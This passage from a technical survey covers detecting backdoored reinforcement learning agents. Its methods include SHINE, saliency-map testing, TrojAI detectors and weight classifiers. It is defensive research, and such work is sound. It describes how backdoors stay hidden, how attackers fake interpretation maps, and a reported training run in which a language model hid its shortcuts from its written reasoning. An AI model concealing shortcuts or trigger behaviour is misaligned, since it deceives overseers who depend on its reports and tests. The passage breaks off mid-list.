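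Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, developed the general theory for agents. Its extended version gives separate definitions of v for the agent's action, for the outcome and for a prediction of the outcome. To explain the outcome, v is the return the agent would actually get if it acted on the revealed features in this state and then carried on as normal. The results for the first junction differ sharply:

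| Quantity explained | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Action: probability of turning right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: value estimate | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The outcome scores are zero because both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The prediction scores are negative because the sign shows that the car is still far away. The outcome scores would also be zero for a trigger that changes the route without changing the reward, so an examiner looking for such a trigger would need to explain the action.

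The answer also depends on how the examiner fills in the hidden features. The usual choice in this framework is to average over states that the agent visits and that match the revealed features. Suppose the car's policy uses only the arrow. Every visited state with a distance of 10 miles also has an arrow to the right, so the distance alone predicts the turn and gets a credit of 0.25, although the policy never uses it. Filling in the hidden features independently of the revealed ones instead gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0. But this can create combinations that never occur, such as an arrow to the left with a distance of 10 miles, and an agent's response to an impossible input is hard to interpret. If a trigger in the recordings always coincides with a harmless event, averaging over visited states will spread the credit over both.

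The other obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs v for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The extended version describes a 4×4 game of Minesweeper as close to the feasible limit. That game has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, while an 80×80 image has 6,400 features if each pixel counts as one.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact calculation of Shapley values with trained networks. One network takes states with some features hidden and learns to predict what the agent would do on average. Another learns to output the Shapley values for all features at once. After training, the examiner can explain any state without repeating the exact calculation. Explaining outcomes takes more work, because the network must estimate the return for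 every combination of a state and a set of hidden features.

### How SHINE recovers a trigger

The methods above score the features of one state at a time, so the examiner has to judge whether a pattern recurs across states. SHINE combines evidence from many states into one candidate trigger, then retrains the agent to ignore it. Yuan and colleagues assume that the defender has a trained policy and can run it in an environment where the trigger sometimes appears, but does not know when or where. The method has five stages.

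1. **Find the steps.** SHINE runs the agent, records its episodes and fits EDGE to them. It uses the version of EDGE with separate weights for each episode. It keeps the most important steps of the failed episodes.
2. **Learn a mask.** The mask has one entry per input feature, equal to 1 if the feature stays visible and 0 if it is hidden. SHINE applies the same mask to all the selected states, and looks for one that hides as much as possible while the agent still takes its original actions.
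3. **Average the visible features.** For a patch, SHINE averages the values of the visible pixels over the selected steps. For a trigger made of an opponent's actions, it finds an unbroken run of important steps in each episode and averages across episodes, which gives a short sequence.
4. **Check the size.** SHINE discards a candidate patch if it covers more than a set share of the input, for example 5%. In an 80×80 image that is 320 pixels, compared with 9 for a patch of 3×3.
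5. **Retrain the agent.** SHINE trains the agent further in the same environment. It limits how far the policy can move from its old behaviour, including on states that do not match the candidate trigger.

SHINE finds the trigger mainly through the mask, which it chooses to maximise the average of log π(a | masked state), where a is the action the agent originally took, minus a small penalty for visible features. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per visible pixel. With all 6,400 pixels visible, the agent moves down with a probability of 0.99, and the score is −0.01 − 0.64 = −0.65. With only the 9 pixels of the patch visible, the probability might be 0.95, and the score is about −0.05, so the mask that keeps only the patch scores much higher. If the agent had moved down because of the ball, hiding the ball would have lowered the probability, and the mask would have kept the ball visible.

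Gradient methods cannot directly train a mask of zeros and ones, so SHINE learns a probability for each entry and uses a smooth approximation of the mask. The masked images are also unlike those the agent was trained on, which can distort its responses.

Yuan and colleagues prove that limiting the largest change in the policy across clean states also limits the change in its return there. In practice, SHINE limits the *average* change, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

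### How well SHINE worked

Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE on Kiourti and colleagues' patch triggers in three Atari games, on Wang and colleagues' standing-still triggers in three contests between simulated bodies, and on teams of agents in StarCraft. They measured recovery with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the recovered trigger that is real with the share of the real trigger that SHINE recovered.

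The F1 score was 0.998 in Pong and Space Invaders and 0.997 in Breakout. It was 0.936 in StarCraft, where the triggers were patterns that could occur naturally. For opponent-action triggers, it ranged from 0.930, in You-Shall-Not-Pass, to 0.981. Neural Cleanse, the classifier defence that Kiourti and colleagues had also tried, scored only 0.268 in Pong.

The repaired agents performed nearly as well as agents that never had a backdoor. The table gives the average score in Pong and the percentage of games won in You-Shall-Not-Pass.

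| Agent | Pong, clean | Pong, with triggers | You-Shall-Not-Pass, clean | You-Shall-Not-Pass, with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.778 | 0.816 | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| Backdoored | 0.680 | −0.010 | 49.8% | 17.9% |
| After plain retraining | 0.286 | 0.032 | 38.4% | 27.8% |
| After SHINE | 0.734 | 0.728 | 49.5% | 48.2% |

Plain retraining means further training in the environment with triggers, without trying to identify them. In Pong, it barely improved the agent's performance when triggers were present and made it much worse when they were absent. It did better elsewhere, raising the win rate with triggers in one StarCraft task from 62.0% to 88.9%, compared with 92.3% for SHINE.

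Finding the right steps was essential. When Yuan and colleagues skipped EDGE and learned the mask from all the recorded states, the retrained Pong agent scored 0.109 with triggers and −0.023 without. This makes sense because one mask then also has to preserve the actions in ordinary frames, and those actions depend on the ball and the paddles.

SHINE needed few failed episodes. With 20 failed and 180 successful episodes of Pong, its F1 score was 0.978, and the repaired agent scored 0.709 without triggers and 0.698 with them. The method also worked when the researchers changed the patch to a cross or an equals sign and varied its size from 3×3 to 6×6. All twelve F1 scores were at least 0.959, and the repaired agents scored between 0.548 and 0.818 with triggers. Finding the trigger took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and retraining took another 5.

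A high F1 score does not guarantee a good repair. Another classifier defence, FeatureRE, recovered the Pong trigger with an F1 score of 0.936, but after the same retraining procedure, its agent scored only 0.293 without triggers and 0.124 with them. The procedure uses the recovered pattern to decide which states are clean, so a few wrong pixels may cause it to misjudge many states.

SHINE also had a smaller advantage when the trigger made the Pong agent act at random instead of forcing one action. The repaired agent scored 0.574 without triggers and 0.530 with them, compared with 0.560 and 0.412 for plain retraining. The mask probably has little consistent behaviour to preserve when actions are random, because the same state can produce a different action each time.

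When the researchers applied SHINE to agents without a backdoor, the agents' scores either stayed about the same or improved. An examiner can therefore try the repair without first proving that a backdoor exists, but a successful run does not prove that there was one.

### What SHINE assumes

SHINE can only find a trigger that has already fired, because it works from failed episodes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that even one failure may be unacceptable in extremely critical applications. They aim to keep the damage from happening again.

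The trigger must also have appeared often enough to study. In the tests, it appeared at each time step with a fixed probability of at least 0.1. Even at 0.1, a 200-step episode would contain about 20 triggered steps, and almost every episode would contain at least one. A trigger that appears in one game out of a thousand would be much harder to find, since most failures might then have other causes. Yuan and colleagues expect the penalty on visible features to filter out those unrelated failures, but they report no experiment that varies their share.

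The trigger also has to lower the agent's return. Yuan and colleagues consider an attack that doesn't lower it unsuccessful and hardly worth defending against. That is reasonable for a game, but SHINE would miss the delivery robot that takes a detour past a particular door.

For patches, SHINE also assumes that the trigger is small and stays in one place. The size check would discard a large trigger even if the mask had found it, and a patch that moves around the screen would defeat a single shared mask. Yuan and colleagues tried to build a moving-patch attack in Pong but could reduce the agent's score by only 30.3% with a forced action and 1.2% with random ones, which they count as a failed attack. They propose learning a separate mask for each state if someone builds a stronger version, but they did not test this against a working attack. An opponent's movements are less of a problem because,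 in the simulated contests, the same input entries always describe the opponent, wherever it goes.

### Flagging single steps

Two years later, *PolicyGuard* compared SHINE with other defences and reported much weaker results for it. SHINE's average AUROC was 0.819 for patch triggers and 0.796 for opponent-action triggers, compared with 0.856 and 0.859 for PolicyGuard's own method.

These figures do not contradict the F1 scores, because the tasks were different. To recover a trigger, SHINE needs only one answer for the whole agent and can pool many steps to find it, so the steps that contain the trigger can outweigh any selected steps that don't. PolicyGuard's test required a separate judgement on each of 10,000 state-action pairs, so every error counted. It also used only the first four steps after a trigger appeared, before the agent had done enough damage to fail.

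The conditions were also less favourable to SHINE. *PolicyGuard* gave every defence access to a clean environment only, so SHINE never saw the trigger that it is designed to extract from failed episodes. *PolicyGuard* did let SHINE read whole episodes before scoring the steps, which a defence that must act immediately could not do. The result is a reason not to use SHINE as a live alarm on an agent whose trigger is still unknown. Once SHINE has recovered a trigger patch from past failures, though, the examiner can check each new frame for that patch, as SHINE does during retraining. *PolicyGuard* did not test that use.

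## Checking that an explanation is true

Attribution methods can produce convincing but wrong explanations. For example, a saliency map of a Pong agent might highlight the score digits at the top of the screen. This would show only that altering those pixels changed the network's output in a few frames, and the altered frames may look unlike any the game draws. To find out whether the agent relies on the score to play, an examiner has to change the score and see whether the agent plays differently.

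### Turning a map into a testable claim

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend writing every claim based on a saliency map in the same form:

{feature} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

In the Pong example, someone might infer from the salient score digits that the agent has learned to use the score to predict the next serve and get the paddle to the ball in time. An experiment could refute this claim, but no result would count against the vaguer claim that the agent "pays attention to the score".

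The examiner can then test the claim in five steps.

1. **Write down the feature, the behaviour and the measurement** before running anything. Here the measurement could be the share of points the agent loses.
2. **Change only that feature**, and change it in the game instead of painting over the picture. If the emulator displays 3–5 in place of 5–3 and draws the rest as usual, the agent sees a frame that the game could produce.
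3. **Run many episodes with and without the change**, from different starting positions. In a game with no randomness, repeating the same start gives the same result every time. One different action also alters everything after it, so the examiner should compare rates of losing, not individual frames.
4. **Make similar changes to features with low saliency.** These are the controls.
5. **Compare the results.** The claim survives if changing the named feature alters the behaviour and changing the controls does not.

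The second step is often the hardest. Atrey and colleagues use "distortion" for a change, such as blurring, that alters the pixels but not the game. They prefer changes to the game itself that preserve the idea under test, such as mirroring a wall of bricks when the claim is about gaps in the wall. The danger is what they call a fat-hand intervention, which also alters something else that matters. For example, moving the ball to test whether the agent tracks it may put the ball out of the paddle's reach, so the agent loses the point even if it tracks the ball well.

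### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The examiner picks 400 starting positions and plays one point from each, then blanks out the score digits and replays the same points. As a control, the examiner does the same with the white border below the court, which had almost no saliency. The ball still bounces where the border was.

| Change to the screen | Saliency of the changed feature | Points lost out of 400 |
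|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 (20%) |
| Score digits blanked out | High | 180 (45%) |
| Bottom border blanked out | Almost none | 172 (43%) |

The control in the last row failed, because hiding the border did about as much harm as hiding the digits. The two differ by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. The agent loses more than twice as many points when it cannot see the score, but this does not prove that the explanation is true. The agent probably plays worse whenever something is missing from a screen that it has always seen complete.

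The examiner now repeats the test, this time showing the agent a wrong score that the game could produce. The agent loses 84 points out of 400, or 21%. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the displayed score could still have a small effect. But it cannot explain much of the agent's success, so the examiner should drop the claim.

A suspected trigger patch needs two tests. Removing it from recorded failures shows whether the agent needs the patch to fail, and adding it to ordinary games shows whether the patch is enough to make the agent fail. A different patch of the same size is a good control. So is a normally trained agent, if the examiner has one, because under Kiourti and colleagues' definition, a trigger must leave such an agent's score roughly unchanged.

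The test can also give misleading results. If two features carry the same information, like the arrow and the distance on the road sign, changing only one may have no effect. An examiner who tests twenty highlighted features at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one false positive, so a positive result needs confirming on new episodes.

### Testing claims about Atari agents

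Researchers have seldom run such tests. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, 46 claims in all. All 46 were based on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the highlighted area, and 40 also included an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only 3 were supported by further experimental evidence.

Those three tests were fairly simple. In the first, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. In the second, they flipped a formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third, maps suggested that an agent in a submarine game had not learned to surface for air, and more runs confirmed that it mostly died of suffocation.

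Some of the other claims were too vague to test. For example, Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone could falsify the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

They then tested three claims of their own, using agents they had trained on Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They ran the games in ToyBox, a reimplementation that lets an experimenter set the position of any object. For each claim they drew three kinds of map: one based on gradients, one on blurring and one on masking whole objects.

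Atrey and colleagues tested the common claim that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it. The tunnel was salient in their map, and if the agent recognised tunnels in general, it should have stayed salient wherever it was. But its saliency weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern, so the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general failed.

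This result is stronger evidence against the interpretation than against the saliency map. If a network responded only to gaps on one side of the wall, an accurate map would show this asymmetry. The experiment also did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels in some positions.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent used the score to choose its route. They changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, and counting down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 runs for the first 1,000 steps.

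All four interventions changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps therefore highlighted a feature that affected play, but their intensity barely indicated which changes would do harm. Because all four interventions altered the score, they do not show whether the agent would have coped better with an equally odd change elsewhere on the screen.

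**Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies near the player looked more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them, but neither of two tests supported this claim. Over 1,000 frames, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, with correlations ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04.

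The blurring maps from the same experiment show why recordings are not enough. In the recorded frames, all five enemies had a weak correlation in the expected direction, between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still had a statistically detectable effect, with a correlation of just −0.13. Something else in the game had probably varied along with distance in the recordings.

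Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. They tested three claims across two games, and picked them partly because the behaviour looked interesting, so the results cannot show how often interpretations of saliency maps are wrong. They do show that a plausible interpretation can be wrong, and that only an experiment will reveal the error.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

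An examiner still has to choose what to test. A 3×3 patch could sit in 6,084 positions on an 80×80 frame, and testing them all at 400 points of Pong per position would take about 2.4 million points. If a map ranks the right position among its top twenty, testing those twenty takes only 8,000 points. A false lead wastes one experiment. Missing the trigger is worse, because the examiner may then never test it, so it is worth testing some regions at random as well.

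Greydanus and colleagues' saliency maps correctly highlighted the hint pixels. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that this was the only case where that study could verify its maps, because the researchers had inserted the pixels themselves. In an ordinary trained agent, nobody knows the true reason for an action, so there is nothing to check the map against. The paper also notes that another study compared saliency with human eye movements, which measure human behaviour and not the agent's computation.

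To test explanation methods on a complex system whose workings are fully known, Maier and colleagues rewrote the Atari 2600 console as a program that supports gradient methods. The program exactly reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games. Researchers can use a gradient method to identify which part of the console's memory or program produced a given pixel, then compare the result with the known mechanism. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown this only in a qualitative study that traces the path from joystick to screen. The known mechanism is also that of the console, not a trained agent, so a method that passes this test could still fail on a policy.

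Planted triggers allow a more direct check because the experimenter knows where they are. An examiner with access to research agents that contain known backdoors could first test whether a map highlights those triggers. If it misses them, there is little reason to trust the method on an unfamiliar policy.

Other researchers have looked for patterns across many saliency maps, which depends less on one person's interpretation of a single frame. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how agents' saliency patterns develop during training. It cites earlier work in which the saliency of Atari agents came to resemble human gaze as the agents improved. An examiner who receives only a finished policy cannot follow its training, but could compare its average saliency in wins and losses.

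### Unnatural inputs

Perturbation methods test how the network responds when part of the frame is missing, but they have to put something in its place. A black square or a grey smear may be unlike anything in training, so the network's response may be poor evidence of how the agent behaves in the game. Atrey and colleagues make the same objection to pixel-level changes in general.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) shows how much the choice of replacement matters. It compares five perturbation methods on agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game.

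Huber and colleagues' main test is an insertion test. It starts with a frame of solid black or random noise, then restores the original pixels in order of saliency, 84 at a time, or about 1.2% of the frame. If the saliency map is right, the network's original output should return quickly. The score is the area under the recovery curve, so higher is better. They measured the chosen action's estimated value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, separately from its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's general value. They also scored random maps as a baseline.

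The table gives the average results for Pac-Man. Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square of the frame at a time, here with black. RISE hides many random parts of the frame at once and averages the results.

| Method | Value, black start | Value, noise start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blurring | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
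| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA scored by far the best on the advantage when the test started from a black frame, but worse than a random map when it started from a noisy one. When Huber and colleagues made SARFA replace pixels with noise, its advantage score from a noisy frame rose to 1.12, but its score from a black frame fell to about the level of the random map. Changing Occlusion Sensitivity's squares from black to grey had a similar effect. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random maps narrowly beat every standard method on the advantage from a noisy frame. The fifth method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding whole segments of the image, did best on most measures in Breakout. No method did well throughout, although the researchers had tuned them by trying 4,918 combinations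 of settings.

These maps therefore show where one kind of damage to the image affects the agent. An examiner looking for a trigger should replace each region with what the game would draw there if the trigger were absent. For a patch in the corner of Pong, that is the plain background colour. Choosing a replacement is harder for an in-distribution trigger, such as lava squares in the shape of a cross, because the replacement has to be another legitimate arrangement of lava.

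The insertion test also feeds unnatural frames to the network, so its scores have the same weakness as the maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, notes that such scores depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them and which output the tester measures. An alternative test for classifiers removes the highlighted features from the training images and retrains the model. Several attribution methods scored close to random rankings in that test. It would be of little use against a backdoor, because retraining produces a different policy that may not have the backdoor.

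### Maps that ignore what the agent learned

A saliency map can look sensible just because it traces the objects on the screen, even if the agent doesn't use them. An examiner can check for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. This erases what the agent learned, so a map that barely changes cannot explain what the agent learned. Huber and colleagues recount that researchers first applied this check to image classifiers and found that some well-known methods failed it.

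Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps for agents depend on the agent's learned weights. They randomised the output layer first, then one more layer at a time, and measured how similar each new map was to the original. Most of the perturbation methods passed. Greydanus and colleagues' method did poorly at the output layer, where randomising the weights changed its maps rather little even though that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action.

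The maps depended too little on the learned weights because the scoring formula adds up the changes in all the outputs. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the weights. They think the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the output layer rather than the agent's reasons for one action. The blur was not the cause, since replacing it with black circles made almost no difference.

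That fix can miss triggers. A patch may cause a mistake by lowering the agent's estimate of the right action's value. Blurring the patch may then leave the chosen action's value unchanged, so a score based only on that value would be zero. The examiner would do better to draw both maps and test any region that either one highlights.

Passing the check is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the learned weights and still highlight the wrong thing. Huber and colleagues use the check to identify methods that do not work at all.

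### When methods disagree

Two saliency maps of the same frame can differ because they measure different things. In Huber and colleagues' experiments, the other methods regularly highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps they examined did. The score is a good indication of how well the game is going, so it affects the value estimate, whereas SARFA is designed to highlight features that favour one action over the others. The maps could therefore both be right. An intervention can show whether a feature changes the agent's behaviour, but counting how many methods highlight it cannot.

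### Effects that carry over time

A map of one frame cannot highlight a trigger that the agent saw earlier and still holds in memory. A trigger can also affect later frames by changing the state of the game. For example, it may make the paddle drift so far out of position that the agent cannot reach the ball, even if it then responds correctly. A map of those later frames would accurately highlight the ball and the paddle, but it would not show the trigger that caused the miss.

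Rerunning whole episodes avoids much of this difficulty because the result includes effects through memory and later states. But such methods are still uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes counterfactual explanations as under-represented in the field.

Atrey and colleagues warn that their procedure would not work well for repeated interventions on agents with memory, because these agents can retain information from earlier interventions. If the examiner erases the patch only after the agent has seen it, the agent may still fail, and the patch will wrongly appear harmless. It is safer to start each run with an empty memory and keep the patch off the screen from the first frame.

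### Explanations that an attacker has altered

The errors described so far were accidental, but *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations* (Huai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can also cause them deliberately. In one attack, the attacker tampers with what the agent observes, so that the agent acts wrongly while the map highlights a region unrelated to that action. In the other, the attacker supplies a trained agent that performs about as well as the original but produces misleading maps. Huai and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the second attack changes performance, so testing the agent's score would be unlikely to reveal the tampering.

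A company that downloads a policy is exposed to the second case. If the supplier is untrustworthy, an attribution map showing the agent watching the ball is not evidence that the policy is clean. Trying several attribution methods may help, but the attacker could have prepared for more than one.

Interventions are harder to fake because they measure what the agent does. An attacker who wants the agent to fail when the trigger appears cannot also make it play well when an examiner puts the same trigger on the screen, unless the policy can distinguish a test from real use. The remaining weakness is that an examiner who tests only the highlighted regions lets the attacker choose what is tested, which is another reason to include random regions. To guard against tampered observations, the examiner can compare the frames the environment produced with those the network received.

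### Reasoning that the agent writes itself

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not be a true account of why they acted. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure made the model mention them less. An examiner who only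 read the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. Written reasoning therefore needs the same kind of test as a saliency map. If a model writes that it chose a supplier for its low price, the examiner can raise the price, run the task again many times and see whether the choice changes.

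## Inspecting an agent that has not yet failed

SHINE needs failed episodes, and a saliency map can highlight a trigger only in a frame that contains it. An examiner who has just received a policy may not have either kind of data. For example, the Pong agent might arrive with no history and win its first hundred test games.

### Why explaining ordinary play may show nothing

Saliency maps for those hundred games would highlight the ball and the paddles, as would maps for a normally trained agent. Both sets of maps could be accurate, since a backdoored policy behaves almost like a clean one on ordinary inputs and accurate explanations of that behaviour should look much the same. A surrogate policy, such as a decision tree fitted to the hundred games, could reproduce every action and still have no branch for the corner patch, because no frame contained the patch.

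Before an agent has failed, an examiner can look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the network's weights or in its response to clean inputs, even when the agent acts normally. The examiner can also search for the trigger by trying many inputs until the agent fails. A trace is only grounds for suspicion, but anyone can replay an input found by a successful search to reproduce the failure.

### The TrojAI test agents

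Much of the evidence about traces comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme, which started in 2020 and ran as a series of competitions. In each round, research teams built detectors using AI models labelled to show which were backdoored. The US standards agency, NIST, then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. Most rounds concerned image or language models, but a few used reinforcement learning agents.

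In LavaWorld, one of the environments Ashcraft and colleagues describe, the agent must cross a grid from one corner to the opposite corner. A line of lava blocks the way except for one gap, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees a 7×7 block of squares, with three numbers for each square, and can move forward, turn left or turn right. The trigger scales or shifts all these numbers, so an attacker would have to tamper with the observation itself. When the trigger is present, the agent walks into the lava.

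Randomized LavaWorld has a more realistic trigger. Ten lava squares lie at random positions on an 11×11 grid, and the in-distribution trigger is a cross of five lava squares, much like Ashcraft and Karra's. The backdoored agents that Ashcraft and colleagues analysed reached the goal in all clean episodes. In 93% of episodes with the cross, they walked into one of its squares, as the attacker intended. These agents were the successful cases, and most agents trained in this environment did not reach the required performance.

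Ordinary testing would rarely expose this backdoor. If the outer ring of the grid is wall, the lava can fall on 79 squares, and a complete cross appears in about one layout in 1,800. An examiner who watched 100 episodes would have about a 5% chance of seeing a cross.

### Attributions on clean inputs

*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looks for traces of a trojan in how a policy evaluates the states it observes. The detector uses the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, which are also used in gradient saliency. Two agents can choose the same actions in every clean state and still have different derivatives, because an action shows only which output is highest, while the derivatives show how the outputs would change if the state were slightly different.

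Suppose a clean agent and a backdoored agent both stop in front of lava and turn left, so an observer can't tell them apart. In the clean agent, the derivative of the score for moving forward with respect to the lava ahead is −6, so the lava strongly lowers that score. In the backdoored agent, the derivative is −0.1, and the agent turns only because the open path on the left raises the score for turning.

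In a real example from Reese and colleagues, a clean agent had negative attributions that discouraged it from moving into the lava, while a backdoored agent in the same state had none. They explain that a backdoored agent has a skewed understanding of which states lead to reward. This makes sense because an agent that earned reward for entering lava in some training episodes could not learn that lava is always bad.

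The detector works in four steps.

1. Run the agent in a clean environment and record the states it visits.
2. For each state, calculate the derivative of every action score, and of the value estimate, with respect to every input. LavaWorld has 147 inputs and four outputs (three action scores and the value estimate), which gives 588 derivatives per state.
3. Measure the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when the agent has no clear preference and low when it strongly favours one action.
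4. Give these numbers to a classifier trained on agents known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier processes each state in the same way and pools the results, so the order of the states does not matter. Its output is the probability that the agent has a backdoor.

The detector reached an AUROC of 99% in LavaWorld when it had enough clean states from long episodes. It reached 98% in Randomized LavaWorld without further tuning. The trigger there was a pattern of lava instead of a distortion of the whole view, so the detector had evidently learned more than the traces of one trigger. But the harmful behaviour in both environments was walking into lava, so the result does not show that the detector would recognise an agent trained to do something else, such as take a detour.

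The explanation based on a lack of negative attributions comes from only one illustrated state. The classifier receives all 588 derivatives for every state and may rely on other patterns in them. A researcher could test this by classifying agents on their negative attributions alone and measuring how far the AUROC falls.

The trace that helps detect a backdoor may also differ between kinds of model. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs using counterfactual attributions* (2023) concerns image classifiers and includes a theoretical result that a backdoored model's attributions are concentrated in a few features. On four TrojAI benchmarks, a detector based on this idea outperformed trigger-reconstruction methods by 23.5%.

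### Detectors that read only the weights

Both the attribution method and its competitors did well in the August 2023 round, which used 296 agents from Randomized LavaWorld. Nineteen detectors from five teams met the organisers' threshold for further analysis, with a mean AUROC of 0.989. This average excludes the detectors that missed the threshold, so it overstates how well a typical entry did. Two teams' detectors averaged 0.999, while those from SRI International, where the attribution method was developed, averaged 0.979.

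Some detectors in the programme never run the agent. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat each weight as a feature. They pick the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean models from backdoored ones, then fit a logistic regression to them. One version first sorts the weights within each layer by size, because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so weights at the same position in two networks may not correspond.

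The method's AUROC was 1.00 in the first LavaWorld round and 0.89 in Randomized LavaWorld, where the best competitor achieved 1.0. Sorting greatly improved detection for image classifiers trained from random weights, but not for these agents, which were also trained from random weights. In Randomized LavaWorld, the AUROC with sorting was 0.87.

A suspicious pattern of weights does not show what the agent might do, or when. Reese and colleagues point out that weight analysis gives only a probability and no explicit evidence such as a trigger, and that attackers can alter the weights to evade it. Because it is fast, they suggest using it to screen models and then searching the suspicious ones for triggers. The attribution method does not recover a trigger either, but it can direct the examiner to particular states and inputs.

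### Agents with memory and continuous control

Two later rounds used harder tasks. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in the first room, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the other end, so its network needs a memory. A pattern of colours on the walls is the trigger that makes the agent choose the wrong object. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a simulated car with continuously variable wheel speeds has to reach a green target and avoid a red one. The trigger is an arrangement of moving blocks around the car, such as one on each side, that makes it drive to the red target.

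| Round | Agents | Qualifying detectors | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

Accuracy was below these averages for some agents. For one Colorful Memory agent, only 5 of the 17 detectors were right. Accuracy was also only 77% for the third of the agents that had no trigger pattern at the far end of the corridor, compared with 92% for the rest. The triggers in that group were probably in the starting room, so the agent would have to remember them until it reached the objects. That may make them harder to detect, but the group contained only 16 agents.

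In Safety Gymnasium, the detectors did worse on more capable agents. Their accuracy was 84% on agents that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in one of the test settings, and 94% on the other agents. This is a bad sign for real inspections, because an attacker would want to supply an agent that performs well.

Huster and colleagues suggest that backdoors may be harder to find in networks with more capacity than their task requires. The Safety Gymnasium results only partly support this. Accuracy was lower for deeper networks than for shallower ones (84% vs. 95%), but higher for wider networks than for narrower ones (94% vs. 85%).

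### Where the reference agents come from

These classifiers need agents already labelled as clean or backdoored. Huster and colleagues' method generally needs about 50 models with the same architecture. A company that has bought one policy for one type of robot would have to train dozens of clean and backdoored versions itself, which may cost more than the policy did.

These versions would also have to resemble the suspect closely. In one object detection round, the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution, and the AUROC of Huster and colleagues' method fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. A new trigger does not always reduce performance this much. When they trained the sorted version of their method on image classifiers with one trigger and tested it on classifiers with another, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

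The networks in the reinforcement learning rounds were also small, and one of Ashcraft and colleagues' LavaWorld designs has fewer than 30,000 weights. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex networks. In an October 2024 round on large language models, the submitted detectors had AUROCs below 0.6. The evaluation team also used basic data poisoning to plant its backdoors in agents, although other researchers had published stealthier methods, so the high scores may not carry over to a more careful attacker.

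### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Searching for the trigger does not require labelled agents. *PolicyCleanse* introduced such a search for two-player contests, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. It keeps the suspect agent's policy fixed and trains a new opponent to make that agent fail, using episodes with two phases.

- In the performing phase, the opponent acts for a set number of steps. At each step, its reward is the negative of the suspect's reward.
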